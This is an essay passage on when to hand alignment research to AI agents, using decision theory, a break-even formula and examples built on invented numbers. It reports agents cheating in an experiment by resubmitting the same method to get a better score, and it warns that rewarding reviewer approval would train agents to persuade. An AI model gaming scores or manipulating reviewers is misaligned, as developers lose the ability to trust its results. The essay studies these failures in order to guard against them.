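*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when an agent with different aims is still worth delegating to. This depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what options it has that the principal lacks (its *reach*).

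In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she should always open it, which gives her 2 on average. If Bob decides for her, he first learns one value that the box doesn't contain. He would earn her 2.33 on average if he wanted exactly what she wants. But half the time opening the box is worth 4 more to him than to her, and half the time it is worth 3 less, so he sometimes opens it when he should leave it shut, and sometimes leaves it shut when he should open it. He earns her only about 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets without him, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a scoring rule that also counts a missed prize as a loss.

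In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, which are worth 0.67 on average to someone who chooses sensibly. Bob has access to those and two better ones, which raises his average to 1.9. He is therefore worth hiring even if he keeps up to 1.23 for himself.

An agent must meet a much higher standard before a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision to it. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should do so only if learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead her to share its preferences between actions. An AI can therefore be a good choice for reducing sycophancy without being fit to run the whole research programme.

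The same reasoning gives a rough test for a single piece of research:

value of handing it over = p × V − (1 − p) × (1 − c) × H − k

Here p is the chance that the agent's result is right, V is the value of a right result, c is the chance that a check catches a wrong one, H is the harm of relying on a wrong one, and k is the cost of checking. The table uses invented numbers for the two tasks described earlier.

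| | Reducing sycophancy in a small model | Judging whether a much more capable model will be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a right result (V) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of catching an error (c) | 95% | 20% |
| Harm of relying on an error (H) | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of checking (k) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value if the agent is right 50% of the time | 4.25 | −36 |
| Value if the agent is right 80% of the time | 7.4 | −9 |
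| How often the agent must be right to break even | about 10% | 90% |

An agent that fails half the time is well worth using for the sycophancy task, but one that is right 80% of the time is not good enough for the judgement about honesty. Human researchers have to meet the same standard. If they are also right 80% of the time but their colleagues catch half of their errors, the value of relying on their verdict is −3. That is better than the agent's −9, but the developer would do better still to hold the model back.

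With real tasks, the developer has to estimate p and c. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn whom to trust by delegating repeatedly and recording the results, but they note that this works less well as the stakes rise. Delay makes learning this way harder still, because a developer can collect hundreds of results on sycophancy in a few weeks but may get only one result on long-term honesty from each generation of models.

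### What to hand over and what to reward

By this test, developers can hand over a task almost completely when they can check the result quickly and undo a mistake with little loss. Searching for training methods that reduce a known failure meets both conditions. So does much of the monitoring of training runs, even at a 79% success rate, provided a missed fault only wastes computing time. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction between drafting an email and sending it. They say open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision.

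People should keep choosing the tests, deciding whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain, and judging whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one, because these decisions determine what a quick score means. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, and METR's findings suggest that AI agents are only beginning to produce test designs that experts want to use. It is less clear that people need to choose the agents' starting ideas. Giving each agent a different direction helped a great deal in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' experiment, but starting from experienced researchers' ideas made no difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

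AI can already be useful for raising arguments and objections on conceptual questions, since a person can often confirm a flaw that someone else has pointed out. Its approval of an argument deserves much less weight. To learn when it deserves more, Bowkis and colleagues would test AI systems on questions that specialists can judge but other people can't, and on research problems whose solutions appeared after the models' training cutoff. They also point out a difficulty for Carlsmith's plan, which is that good performance on checkable tasks may not carry over to conceptual ones, and nobody can measure whether it does without a way to evaluate the conceptual work.

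How strongly to reward a measured result depends on how much of the job the measurement covers. Chen and colleagues rewarded agents strongly, but made it hard to raise the score by improving in only one way. They combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, where an ordinary average would have given it 53%. When they used just one test, the improvements didn't generalise.

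Strong rewards also favour methods that score well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations above average. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score. The researchers therefore used a hidden test to choose among the leading methods, then assessed the winner in simulated conversations that had not been used to choose it.

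Many research tasks require both a result that a test can score and an interpretation that it can't. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a large reward for the score will draw effort away from the interpretation. A developer can separate the two tasks by rewarding one agent for the score and having a person, or a differently trained AI, interpret the result. Rewarding an agent when reviewers approve of its interpretation would train it to persuade them, so their ratings should count for little in training until later results show that the reviewers are usually right.
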